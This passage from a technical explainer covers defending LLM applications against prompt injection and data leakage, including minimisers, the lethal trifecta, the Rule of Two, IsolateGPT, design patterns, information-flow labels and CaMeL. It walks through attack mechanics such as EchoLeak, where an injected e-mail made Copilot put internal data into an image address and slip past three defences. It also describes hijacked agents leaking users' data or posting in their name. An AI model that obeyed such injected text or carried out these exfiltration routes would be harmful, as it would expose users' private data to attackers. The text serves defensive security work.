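| This order's status and delivery date | Both, within the full record | Both | The order function copies out the two fields | Both |
| Home address | Full text | A handle, when the customer asks about the address | The chat page fills in the address for the logged-in customer | The fact that the shop has an address |
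| Name, e-mail address, telephone number, date of birth, card digits, past orders | Everything | Nothing | The account page shows them after login | Nothing |
| Staff notes and fraud flag | Full text, with an instruction to keep quiet | Nothing | Every refund request goes to staff, who can see the flag | Nothing, if all customers get the same reply |
| Discount code | The code and the rule for giving it out | Yes or no | A function checks the delivery date and applies the discount to the account | Whether the parcel is over a week late |
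| Carrier's API key | The key | A tracking tool with no input for a key | The tool's function adds the key | Tracking results for this customer's parcels |
| Other customers' orders | A tool that searches all orders | A tool that accepts an order number | The database checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer | This customer's own orders |

The design in the last row removes the confused deputy problem because the tool takes the customer's identity from the login session. The order function also no longer returns the delivery note, so an attacker can't use the note to plant instructions.

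The redesign doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from misleading customers. The assistant could still tell a customer to confirm a card number on a fake website, and the customer might do it.

### Letting a model choose the fields

The shop's developers could fill in this table because their assistant has only a few tasks. No one could do that for a personal assistant that books a restaurant one day and answers a doctor's questions the next. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a separate model, the minimiser, to choose the data for each task.

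AirGapAgent is designed to protect user data from outside parties who invent a situation in which sharing it would seem reasonable. In one example, a restaurant's booking system claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless they learn the user's age. Before any conversation with the restaurant, a model called the minimiser receives the user's task, the user's profile and a general privacy instruction, and selects the details the task requires. A second model then talks to the restaurant with access to only those details. Nothing the restaurant writes reaches the minimiser, so an invented emergency can expose only the details already selected. If the restaurant has a good reason to need more, the system asks the user.

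The researchers, most of them at Google, tested this with 20 invented profiles and four models of the time. The table compares AirGapAgent with an ordinary agent that had the whole profile in its context. "Answered" is the percentage of appropriate questions answered correctly when there was no attack. "Withheld" is the percentage of private details that stayed private when the outside party attacked.

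| Model | Answered, ordinary agent | Answered, AirGapAgent | Withheld, ordinary agent | Withheld, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.9 | 88.7 | 45.2 | 96.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 74.1 | 65.5 | 37.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 31.4 | 86.8 |
| Mistral Large | 87.1 | 83.2 | 34.8 | 90.9 |

Every ordinary agent leaked more than half of the private details after a single misleading question. AirGapAgent prevented most of these leaks, but with Gemini Ultra it failed to answer roughly one in ten appropriate questions.

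These figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the easier of two sets of multiple-choice questions. When the test included more ambiguous details and tasks and the agent answered in its own words, AirGapAgent withheld 84% on Gemini Ultra. That model had also labeled which details were appropriate for which task, so its results partly measure its agreement with its own labels. Today's models would probably recognize the alien story as a trick without help, but AirGapAgent's protection doesn't depend on that.

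The minimiser made most of its mistakes on everyday details. In the tests that included the harder cases, it never passed on a Social Security number or a list of medications that the task did not call for. But it passed on the user's name in 37% of the cases where it should have withheld it, age in 50% and weekly hours of exercise in 60%. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the general area, such as health care or recommendations, instead of a precise task, the share of private details it withheld fell from 90% to 57%.

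### How little is enough?

Judging a minimiser requires knowing how much data a task needs. Zhou and colleagues measured this for 533 prompts, some from real chatbot conversations and others from medical and legal question sets. Software detected the personal details in each prompt, and each detail could be kept, made vaguer or replaced with a label.

The researchers' program first tries hiding each detail on its own, and keeps the detail if redacting it and abstracting it both spoil the answer. It then starts with the most heavily redacted version of the prompt and restores information one step at a time, trying the more private versions first, until the answer is good enough. The order of the search matters because *n* undecided details allow up to 3^*n* versions. For the chatbot prompts, code put the hidden details back into the text, and GPT-4o then judged whether the answer was as good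 as the one to the full prompt.

On the chatbot prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details, needed only a vaguer version of 8.6%, and needed the other 5.7% as written. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% unchanged. On the medical and legal questions, GPT-4.1 managed with 98% of the details redacted, but the researchers included only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times out of five, so this is weak evidence about difficult cases.

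People often give the most capable model every detail of a sensitive matter, although it needs the fewest. But models are poor at judging which details they need. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to decide directly which details to hide, they usually left more in the prompt than GPT-5 had required. They also tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them, even though their instructions said that removal protects better. AirGapAgent's minimiser relies on the same kind of judgement.

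The search can't serve as a minimiser because, for an ordinary chatbot prompt, it has to send the model the full text to get an answer for comparison, which exposes the details. It also doesn't always find the true minimum. When models chose directly what to hide, some of their choices concealed more than the search did and still produced a good answer.

### Pruning what is on the screen

An agent that operates a computer for its user often receives the accessibility tree, a structured description of everything on the screen that was designed for assistive software such as screen readers. If the user asks for help answering an e-mail while a notification shows a login code, the tree can include that code. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs on the user's device and prunes the tree before it goes to a model on a remote server.

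A small neural network gives each element on the screen two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task. Code removes every element with a necessity score below 1. If a remaining element scores 5 or more for sensitivity, the code masks its contents but leaves the element in place, so the agent can still find a password box without reading the password.

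The researchers tested MINIM on 662 screen-task pairs, based on simulated shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages with added login codes, password prompts and private notifications. They measured leakage by adding up the unneeded elements that got through, weighted by sensitivity and length. MINIM leaked 10.1% as much as sending the whole screen, while keeping 94.9% of the elements critical to the task and 99.3% of the critical buttons and input fields. General-purpose language models instructed to do the same scoring leaked 19% to 31%. MINIM leaked most on Reddit, at 13.5%, where posts mix public discussion with personal details.

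Yu and colleagues did not have an agent carry out the tasks, so their results don't include a success rate. The missing 5% of critical elements could matter a lot, because a task with many steps can fail at any of them. Their leakage measure also excludes sensitive data that the task needs, so it can't measure how much the masking protects. With the masking switched off, leakage rose only from 10.10% to 10.14%. Masking does measurably better than deleting the same elements, which would have reduced the share of surviving critical buttons and fields to 96.5%.

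### Rewriting what the model sends to tools

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) leaves the model's context as it is and changes the tool calls that the model writes. This protects users from the companies that run the tools, but not a secret from someone reading the chat.

In a first test, three models handled 20 everyday requests, and between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained personal details that the tool did not need. Telling the models to share as little as possible lowered this to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. In the paper's opening example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital, when the city would have been enough.

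ToolMinimize intercepts each call before it leaves. It searches the inputs for sensitive details, uses the tool's description to work out which inputs the tool requires, and then deletes the surplus details, makes them less precise or puts in harmless substitutes. It also calculates a privacy cost for each call,

cost = Σ *S* × *E* × *N*

where the sum runs over the details it has found. *S* is a detail's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data-protection contract. *N* is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. In the hospital example, the name of the hospital counts 4 and the street and postcode 3 each, for a cost of 10. After ToolMinimize has replaced them with "New York, NY", the cost is 0.

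Across 307 calls written by the three models, the average cost fell by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. Li and Xu also report that all these calls remained valid, meaning only that each still had the right form and the inputs their benchmark listed as necessary. When they ran 20 scenarios to the end with simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed the address. On 50 scenarios from outside their benchmark, only 60% passed the validity test.

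The measured overhead also doesn't account for anything the program fails to detect. The standard version finds only 43.5% of direct identifiers such as e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, and an add-on for recognising names raises this to 73.9%. The standard version also leaves the text of e-mails unchanged, because an e-mail tool can't work without it. In an optional step, a language model judges each detail in that text, which adds about 0.8 seconds per call.

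### The minimiser has to see the data too

A minimiser that reads everything to decide what to withhold has the secret in its own context. Moving the secret there is worthwhile when the minimiser has less contact with outsiders than the model it protects. AirGapAgent's minimiser finishes before any outsider has written anything, and its output goes only to the second model. MINIM's network stays on the user's device and can't write text. A malicious web page might cause the network to give an element the wrong score, so that the element is wrongly kept or removed, but could not make it send a message. Yu and colleagues did not test such pages because they excluded prompt injection from their study.

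AirGapAgent's separation assumes the user's data contains nothing written by an attacker. This assumption is reasonable for a profile with 26 fields but not for a mailbox, because anyone can send the user an e-mail. The e-mail could state that every booking requires a bank account number, and a minimiser that reads the mailbox will read that claim too.

A minimiser can sometimes decide which fields a task needs without seeing their values. AirGapAgent's minimiser first judges which fields are needed, then copies out their contents. The first step requires only the field names, and ordinary code could do the copying. The model would then choose between "allergies" and "driver's licence" without seeing what either contains. This isn't possible for free text, where the sensitive part has no label. In ToolMinimize's optional step, Li and Xu had GPT-4o judge the details, so an operator who copied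 their set-up would send those details to OpenAI, which might not otherwise receive them.

When a minimiser withholds too much, the task usually fails noticeably, and the system can ask the user for the missing detail. But this lets an outsider who can't get a date of birth from the agent try to get it from the user, who may approve the request just to get a table booked.

If the minimiser withholds too little, nobody may notice, but the outsider can obtain only the details it let through. The minimiser selects the data once per task, so repeated attempts by the outsider don't add to its mistakes. Developers can limit these mistakes further by having code exclude fields that no task should need, such as passwords, before the minimiser runs. They also have to make sure the protected model has no tool that opens the full profile, because the model could use it to fetch whatever the minimiser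 left out.

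## Which components should be allowed to connect?

Some assistants need private data to work. A program that summarises a mailbox has to read the mail, so its developers can't protect the mail by keeping it out of the model's context. They can still choose what else to connect to the model, which determines whether an attacker who takes control of the model can get the mail out.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) lists three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to text or images that an attacker can control, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to fetch private data and send it out.

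The outgoing channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can be one, even if it only loads an image or shows a link for the user to click, because the address can contain the stolen data. One tool may also supply all three capabilities. The official MCP server of GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, could read problem reports that anyone can file publicly, read private code, and then publish proposed changes.

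Willison lists 14 products affected by this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. The vendors fixed almost all of these faults promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. That fix works when one company controls every connection. But when a user installs a file reader from one developer and a web browser tool from another, perhaps neither developer has examined the combination.

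The trifecta covers only data theft by an attacker. A model can also accidentally put private data into a message to the wrong person, so an agent that reads only trusted text still needs data minimisation.

### Drawing the application as a graph

Developers can look for the trifecta by drawing the application as a directed graph. Each component is a point, and so is the attacker. An arrow runs from one point to another if the software lets text or data pass that way. Write *u* ⇝ *v* if a path of arrows leads from *u* to *v*. An attacker *a* can cause the theft of data *d* only if there is some component *c* for which

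*a* ⇝ *c*, *d* ⇝ *c* and *c* ⇝ *a*.

The data has to travel along some path from *d* to *a*, and the attacker can cause that only by influencing at least one component on the path. That component, *c*, is usually a model, but it can be ordinary code, such as code that fills in a handle wherever a hijacked model has written one.

If there is only one such route, cutting any one of its arrows stops the attack. Most applications have several, and the developer has to cut each of them. Removing an agent's e-mail tool does little good if its chat window still loads images from any address.

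An attacker's text can pass through several models. If a sub-agent reads a malicious web page and returns a summary, that summary may carry the attacker's text to the lead agent. The lead agent never opened a web page itself, so a developer who checked its tools one by one would wrongly conclude that it reads only trusted text.

In a public chatbot, an attacker can both send input and read the replies through the chat. The developer can't remove either path without removing the chatbot, so the only path left to cut is the one from the data to the model. This is why the shop's redesign dealt mainly with the data its assistant receives.

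A developer can also limit what a connection carries instead of removing it. If code accepts only one of *n* fixed answers from a component, each message carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and an attacker cannot send a sentence of instructions through the connection.

### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's e-mail and files to answer employees' questions. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found a vulnerability in it that let data leak out, which they called EchoLeak. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) classifies it as an "LLM Scope Violation". In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how the data moved.

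An outsider sends an employee an e-mail that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, its search may retrieve the e-mail along with internal documents, and all of them enter the same context. Copilot then follows the instructions and puts details from the documents into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's program displays the answer, it loads the image without the employee having to click on anything, and the request carries the details to the attacker's server.

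Microsoft had three defences on this path. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy allowed images only from approved domains. Aim Labs got past all three. The browser policy failed because it checked only the address the browser contacted, and an approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses.

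Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. On the day of the disclosure, Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so it shows that the path was open but not how often criminals use such paths.

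Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outsiders' text from internal documents. They suggest, for example, wrapping the outside text in tags and instructing the model not to obey anything inside them. The outside text still enters the model's context, so this method depends on the model following that instruction. They also mention reports that Microsoft introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This removes the connection between those messages and the model, but Copilot may then miss a message that the employee needed.

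### The Rule of Two and the privilege-drop rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for designers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

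An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's outgoing channel because "change state" also includes actions such as deleting a file or placing an order.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot, which reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could tell it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developers can remove untrusted input (A) by letting the bot process mail only from trusted senders. They can remove private data (B) by running the bot without any real data, which is useful only for testing. Or they can restrict outgoing messages (C) by letting the bot write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft before it goes out.

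An agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The opposite order would be unsafe because the private data would still be in the context when the agent reached the internet. The agent would need a fresh context before going online.

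The rule is too loose for agents that combine A and C. Willison pointed out in a correction to *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrusted input plus the power to change state can do harm even when no private data is involved. An agent that reads web pages and posts on a forum could, for example, be hijacked into posting abuse under its user's name. Meta's wording also doesn't make clear whether saving a note to the agent's own memory counts as changing state. If it doesn't, an instruction from a web page could remain there until a later session in which the agent has private data.

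For an ordinary e-mail assistant, the rule can seem too strict. People want help with messages from strangers, and a useful reply often draws on the inbox, so the assistant needs all three properties and the user must approve every message. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that some background tasks have no good time to ask for approval.

The rule that David C recommends, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the context contains text from several people, the natural reading is that the model keeps only the privileges they all have:

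*P*(model) = *P*(author 1) ∩ *P*(author 2) ∩ … ∩ *P*(author *n*)

A model that is processing a stranger's e-mail should not be allowed to read the user's inbox, because the stranger is not allowed to read it. This restriction removes the attacker's advantage in a confused deputy attack, since the hijacked model can do only what the attacker could already do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions the agent is authorised to take, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf it is acting.

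The privilege-drop rule forbids a lot of useful work. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's meeting request could not check its user's calendar to propose a time. Taking away a model's tools also does not remove private files already in its context, so the developer has to clear the context as well. And the software has to identify who wrote each passage, which is difficult when a colleague's document contains a paragraph copied from a website.

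The table applies the three approaches to four agents.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege-drop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' e-mails, searches the inbox, sends replies | Unsafe | Allowed with human approval | No access to the inbox while it handles a stranger's e-mail |
| Reads web pages, posts on a forum as its user, has no private data | No objection | Allowed | No posting as the user after reading a stranger's page |
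| Reads customers' comments and private sales figures, reports only to a manager | No objection | Allowed | No access to the figures while it handles the comments |
| Reads only trusted colleagues' documents, opens private files, sends e-mail | No objection | Allowed | Allowed as far as those colleagues' own rights go |

The trifecta is the most useful of the three tests for keeping data secret, because it rules out connections only where theft is possible. In the third row, an injected comment could falsify the report but could not get the sales figures out. The privilege-drop rule is more useful for limiting actions. In the second row, it is the only test of the three that would prevent an attacker from posting in the user's name.

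### A separate environment for each app

These rules identify dangerous combinations, but developers also need a way to build applications that avoid them. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) examines assistants that run apps from many developers. The apps usually all share one context, so text from any of them can influence how the model uses the others.

IsolateGPT runs each app in a spoke, a separate process with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's requests, decides which app should handle them and carries all messages between spokes. Wu and colleagues assume that the hub and the system it runs on are trustworthy, but that an attacker can publish a malicious app or get malicious text into an honest one. They aim to stop an app from controlling other apps or stealing data from them or the hub, but don't try to stop attacks that stay within one app.

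Suppose a user wants to send an e-mail with a file from a cloud drive attached. The messages pass as follows:

1. The hub gives the request to the e-mail spoke, along with any data it needs.
2. The e-mail spoke's model works out that it needs a file, and its spoke asks the hub for that function. It does not learn which app will provide the file.
3. The hub replies with the exact format that the request and the answer must have.
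4. The e-mail spoke sends a request in that format, and the hub forwards it to the drive spoke.
5. The drive spoke's answer returns through the hub in the same way.

Ordinary code handles all these exchanges and drops any message with the wrong format. This check can't exclude malicious instructions in free text, so the user must also approve the request for help, the message and the answer, unless they have already granted a longer-lasting permission. Before any app runs, the hub plans which apps the task needs. If a spoke asks for something outside that plan, the user sees a warning.

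Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission request, and each request carried a warning. A user who approved every request would therefore have let through at most 7.6% of the attacks, while one who heeded the warnings would have stopped them all. No real users took part, so the experiment can't show where the true rate would fall between those limits.

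Isolation also prevented a leak that involved no attacker. In one case study, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description included a request for any personal information already on record, and the system without isolation gave the app the medical details. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission to share the data. The user refused and then had to supply the booking details by hand.

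IsolateGPT completed the test tasks as well as the other system did. For about three quarters of the queries, it took less than 30% longer. But when apps had to work together, the average time nearly doubled, from 25 to 49 seconds. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Wu and colleagues started every spoke from scratch and had not optimised the software, so a finished product might do better.

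An e-mail app reads strangers' messages, holds private mail and sends replies, so a single spoke contains the whole trifecta. IsolateGPT separates apps from one another, but this does not separate trusted from untrusted text within an app. Its main protection here is requiring the user to approve irreversible actions such as sending a message.

### A model that reads but cannot act

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) divides applications according to who may have written the text. Its six patterns share the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

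The simplest pattern uses the model only to choose from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order. The model never sees what the action returns, so text in the result can't influence it. This pattern is very safe but gives up most of what a language model can do.

In a more flexible design, the model commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an e-mail to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the e-mail, because that text comes from the calendar.

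A developer can keep untrusted text away from the planning model by using two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's instructions and has the tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as VAR.

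For example, the quarantined model might find an e-mail address in a document. The privileged model then calls the e-mail tool with VAR as the recipient, and code replaces VAR with the address. VAR works like a handle, except that it is meant to protect the privileged model from a value that may contain an attack.

An attacker can still fool the quarantined model. For example, it might return the attacker's address instead of the right one, and the privileged model would not detect the error. The quarantined model could also leak any private data the developer gives it. If it uses the user's confidential mail to draft a reply to a stranger, instructions in the stranger's message could cause it to include confidential data in the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a draft could contain data hidden in invisible characters, so even an attentive user might approve it. A quarantined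 model should therefore receive the untrusted text and the question about it, but no private data.

An application can process each of many documents with a separate quarantined model and restrict that model's output to a number or a yes or no. For example, to collect this month's invoices, the application can have each model output only whether its file is an invoice, then have another model e-mail the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can be included by mistake, but its author could have achieved the same result by writing an invoice.

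Another pattern removes text from the context between steps, which helps against attacks that users type themselves. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tells it to offer a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. Code then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes the quote from the query's result alone. As a result, the quote can't reflect anything else the customer said.

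Trimming the context fails if an injected instruction survives in what remains. In one design for a medical chatbot, the model summarises a patient's symptoms and code then deletes the original message, but the model could copy an injected instruction into the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using a fixed form with no free-text fields, provided that the symptoms fit it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications on paper but did not measure how often their design patterns stop attacks or how many tasks they disrupt. For strict versions, the security argument rests on what the code allows to pass, so it doesn't need these measurements, but they are needed to assess the loss of usefulness. The patterns suit applications with a known purpose. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while those agents depend on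 current kinds of language model.

### What popular agents do

When a user of an ordinary operating system runs several programs in sequence, each program receives only what the previous one explicitly passes on. A later program can't look at a confidential file that an earlier one opened.

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues examined whether four widely used open-source agents had anything similar. OpenClaw is the original, IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot is a minimal version, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper. Because the tools in each agent share one context, the output of a faulty or malicious tool can influence how the agent uses the next one. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate policy for isolating tools from one another. Old tool results were removed from the context only when the user asked for a summary or the context became too long.

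The researchers tried 16 attacks, up to three times each, mostly against the agents' default settings. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot, although a few did not apply to those two. Two attacks worked on every agent. In one, a user obtained data belonging to another user of the same agent. In the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to an outsider. NemoClaw's wrapper protected the computer it ran on against most attacks, but the wrapper surrounds the whole agent and does not separate the agent's users from one another.

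These tests used an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5 on two of the agents. In IronClaw, the model returned only a redacted version of the other user's secret, but in OpenClaw the same attack succeeded. Using a better model therefore did not remove the need to keep the users' data apart.

Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own limited context, with explicit inputs and outputs, and each user a separate session and workspace. They consider this feasible but did not build it. Their results apply to agents that people install and extend themselves, in the versions available that spring. They did not examine hosted coding assistants, whose makers control the tools more tightly.

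### The shop's connections redrawn

The shop's redesigned assistant receives little data, but its developers want to add three features. Customers ask whether a product is any good, so the assistant should be able to use reviews. Some customers also want to know what delivery instructions they gave. The employees who handle refund requests would like a model to summarise each case.

If the assistant read product reviews directly, an attacker could post one instructing it to display an image whose address contained the customer's order details, much as in EchoLeak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a safer design, in which a separate model without tools reads each review and marks fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". Code adds up the marks and the assistant receives only the totals, so a malicious review has no more influence than a dishonest favourable one.

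The delivery note doesn't have to reach a model, because the chat page can fill it in from a handle, as it does with the address.

The refund feature is the most dangerous. It would send a customer's explanation to the staff assistant, which would also read the fraud flag and the staff notes. If that assistant drafted the reply to the customer, an instruction in the explanation could make it include the flag. A developer who checked only the customer-facing assistant would miss this problem. To prevent the leak, the shop can show the staff assistant's summary only to employees, who then choose a standard reply for code to send. An instruction in the explanation could still distort the summary, so the staff screen should also show the flag and past claims straight from the database.

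The chat page also needs a restriction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may trick an honest customer into pasting in a malicious prompt, which could send the customer's data to the attacker through a link or an image. The shop can limit the page to plain text, with no images and no links except those supplied by the shop's own code.

| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
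| Customer | Support assistant | Any text |
| Order function | Support assistant | Delivery date, and a status from a fixed list, for this customer's order |
| Product reviews | Review readers, which have no tools | One review each |
| Review readers | Counting code | Marks in fixed categories |
| Counting code | Support assistant | Totals |
| Support assistant | Chat page | Plain text and handles |
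| Support assistant | Refund queue | The order number and the customer's explanation |
| Refund queue, staff notes and fraud flag | Staff assistant | The case in hand |
| Staff assistant | Staff screen | A summary |
| Employee | Customer | One of the standard replies |

Because the carrier writes the original status, code translates it into a value from a fixed list and passes on none of the carrier's text. The customer's explanation remains free text because staff need to read it, so the staff assistant's outgoing connections have to be restricted instead. If the shop later lets that assistant e-mail the carrier about a lost parcel, one model will again have access to the explanation, the fraud flag and a way to send data out.

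## How can software track where private data goes?

The shop's table of connections determines which components can exchange data, but doesn't restrict what they send. If the table lets the staff assistant e-mail the carrier, an e-mail about a lost parcel can also mention the fraud flag. With information-flow control, software labels each piece of data with who may learn it, and gives everything derived from that data a label at least as strict. Before sending a message, the software checks the message's label against its recipients.

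### Labels and how they combine

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), worked out the theory for computers that held files of different secrecy levels, such as those of governments and armies. Most access controls of the time checked whether a program could open a file, but not where the program put the contents afterwards. Denning gave every file, variable and user a security class. A program may put a result calculated from *a*₁ to *a*ₙ into *b* only if

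class(*a*₁) ⊕ class(*a*₂) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*)

where ⊕ combines classes and → means "may flow to". In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may flow only to places cleared for medical data, and a combination of medical and financial information only to places cleared for both.

Under a few mild assumptions, such classes form a lattice. Among the classes at least as strict as any given two, there is a single least strict one, and anything made from data in both belongs to it. If each step of a program follows the rule, so does the whole sequence, so software can check one step at a time.

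Data can also flow without anyone copying it. Suppose a program e-mails a customer only if the fraud flag is off. The e-mail contains nothing from the customer's record, but whether it arrives reveals the flag. Denning called this an implicit flow, and it is much harder to track than copying because the software has to account for actions the program did not take.

For an application built on a language model, a convenient label is the set of people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use such labels. Only someone entitled to read both of two documents may read a text based on both, so combining labels means taking the intersection:

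readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(input *n*)

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla. The software allows a message if every recipient is in the message's set of permitted readers.

Costa and colleagues also label data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. The software can refuse important actions that a model chose after reading untrusted text, which limits what an attacker can make the model do. The labels for readers limit what a hijacked model can leak.

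### An order, a summary and a message

Suppose the carrier has lost a parcel, and an employee asks the staff assistant to read the order, summarise the problem and message the carrier. The shop has labelled the order's fields:

- parcel number and delivery address: {customer, staff, carrier};
- price: {customer, staff};
- fraud flag: {staff}.

The outcome depends on which fields the order tool returns.

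| Step | Parcel number and address | The same, plus the price | The same, plus the price and fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | {customer, staff, carrier} | {customer, staff, carrier} ∩ {customer, staff} = {customer, staff} | {customer, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff} |
| 2. Summarise it | {customer, staff, carrier} | {customer, staff} | {staff} |
| 3. Message the carrier | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

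When the tool returns the price, the software blocks the message even if the summary never mentions the price. The software cannot determine which parts of the context affected the model's output, so it treats the output as depending on all of them.

This caution is inconvenient here, but it covers leaks that output filters miss, because the label depends only on what the model received, not on what it wrote.

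### Why labels spread

Each document that enters a context can only shrink the set of permitted readers. After document *t*, the label is

*L*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁ ∩ readers(document *t*)

and intersection never adds anyone. Suppose a supplier may read 80% of the documents an agent opens, and that these permissions are independent. The chance that the agent may still write to the supplier is 0.8^10, or about 11%, after ten documents, and about 1% after twenty. A single private document is enough to bar everyone outside its label, whatever the model writes next, even a remark about the weather. Security researchers call this label creep.

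One remedy is to estimate which documents influenced an output and combine only their labels. *APPA* (2026), which presents another tracking system, mentions this approach but keeps the strict rule. The experiments on covert leakage suggest that the strict rule is wiser for secrets, since an estimate could easily miss such subtle influences.

Separate contexts avoid the problem without guessing. If one model call reads the parcel number and address and another reads the staff notes, the first call's output keeps the label {customer, staff, carrier}, and only the second call's output is restricted to staff. In a shared context, all output would be restricted to staff. Isolating model calls and giving each one little data therefore makes tracking more useful, because each label then describes only the few things that call received.

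Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much this helps. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, spread the calls over 5 to 20 agents, and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data was labeled sensitive from then on. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under that label, since software might block such calls.

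Adding agents lowered this share, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. An orchestrator that relayed every message also picked up every label, so with four sensitive calls, the share of exposed calls was about five percentage points higher than with direct connections. But monitoring direct connections between all agents takes a lot of work, since 5 agents have 10 possible links and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation ran no models and had only two labels, so it shows the direction of these effects but not their size in a real application.

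Applications therefore also need declassification, a deliberate decision to give a result a looser label than its inputs. In the shop's lateness check, for example, the order's internal history may be for staff only, but the developer has decided to let the customer see the yes-or-no answer. Tracking makes such decisions explicit, so a reviewer can check each one.

### CaMeL: a program the planner writes blind

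CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps labels from spreading to the planning model by never showing it the data. The name stands for Capabilities for Machine Learning. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the lost parcel, the program might be:

```
order = get_order(1042)
summary = ask_reader("Describe the problem",
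                     order.number, order.address)
send_message("carrier", summary)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before anyone opens the order. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs them. When the program needs a model to read something, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model without tools and stores the answer as a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes two records on each value, *Sources* for where it came from and *Readers* for who may see it. Policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs before each tool call. In this example, the policy for `send_message` would check that the carrier is among the readers of `summary`.

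Because of these records, CaMeL's quarantined model can receive private data, unlike the one in Willison's original design. Its answer inherits the restrictions on everything the model read, so the interpreter can block the answer from going to anyone who isn't allowed to see that data.

CaMeL treats the user's request, the privileged model, the tools, the interpreter and the policy writers as trusted. If they all work as intended, text in a document cannot change the plan, and a value cannot reach anyone the policy excludes. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false summary. CaMeL also does not cover user requests to follow a document's instructions, such as paying a bill as a file directs, because an attacker who alters the file is then exploiting an instruction the user really gave.

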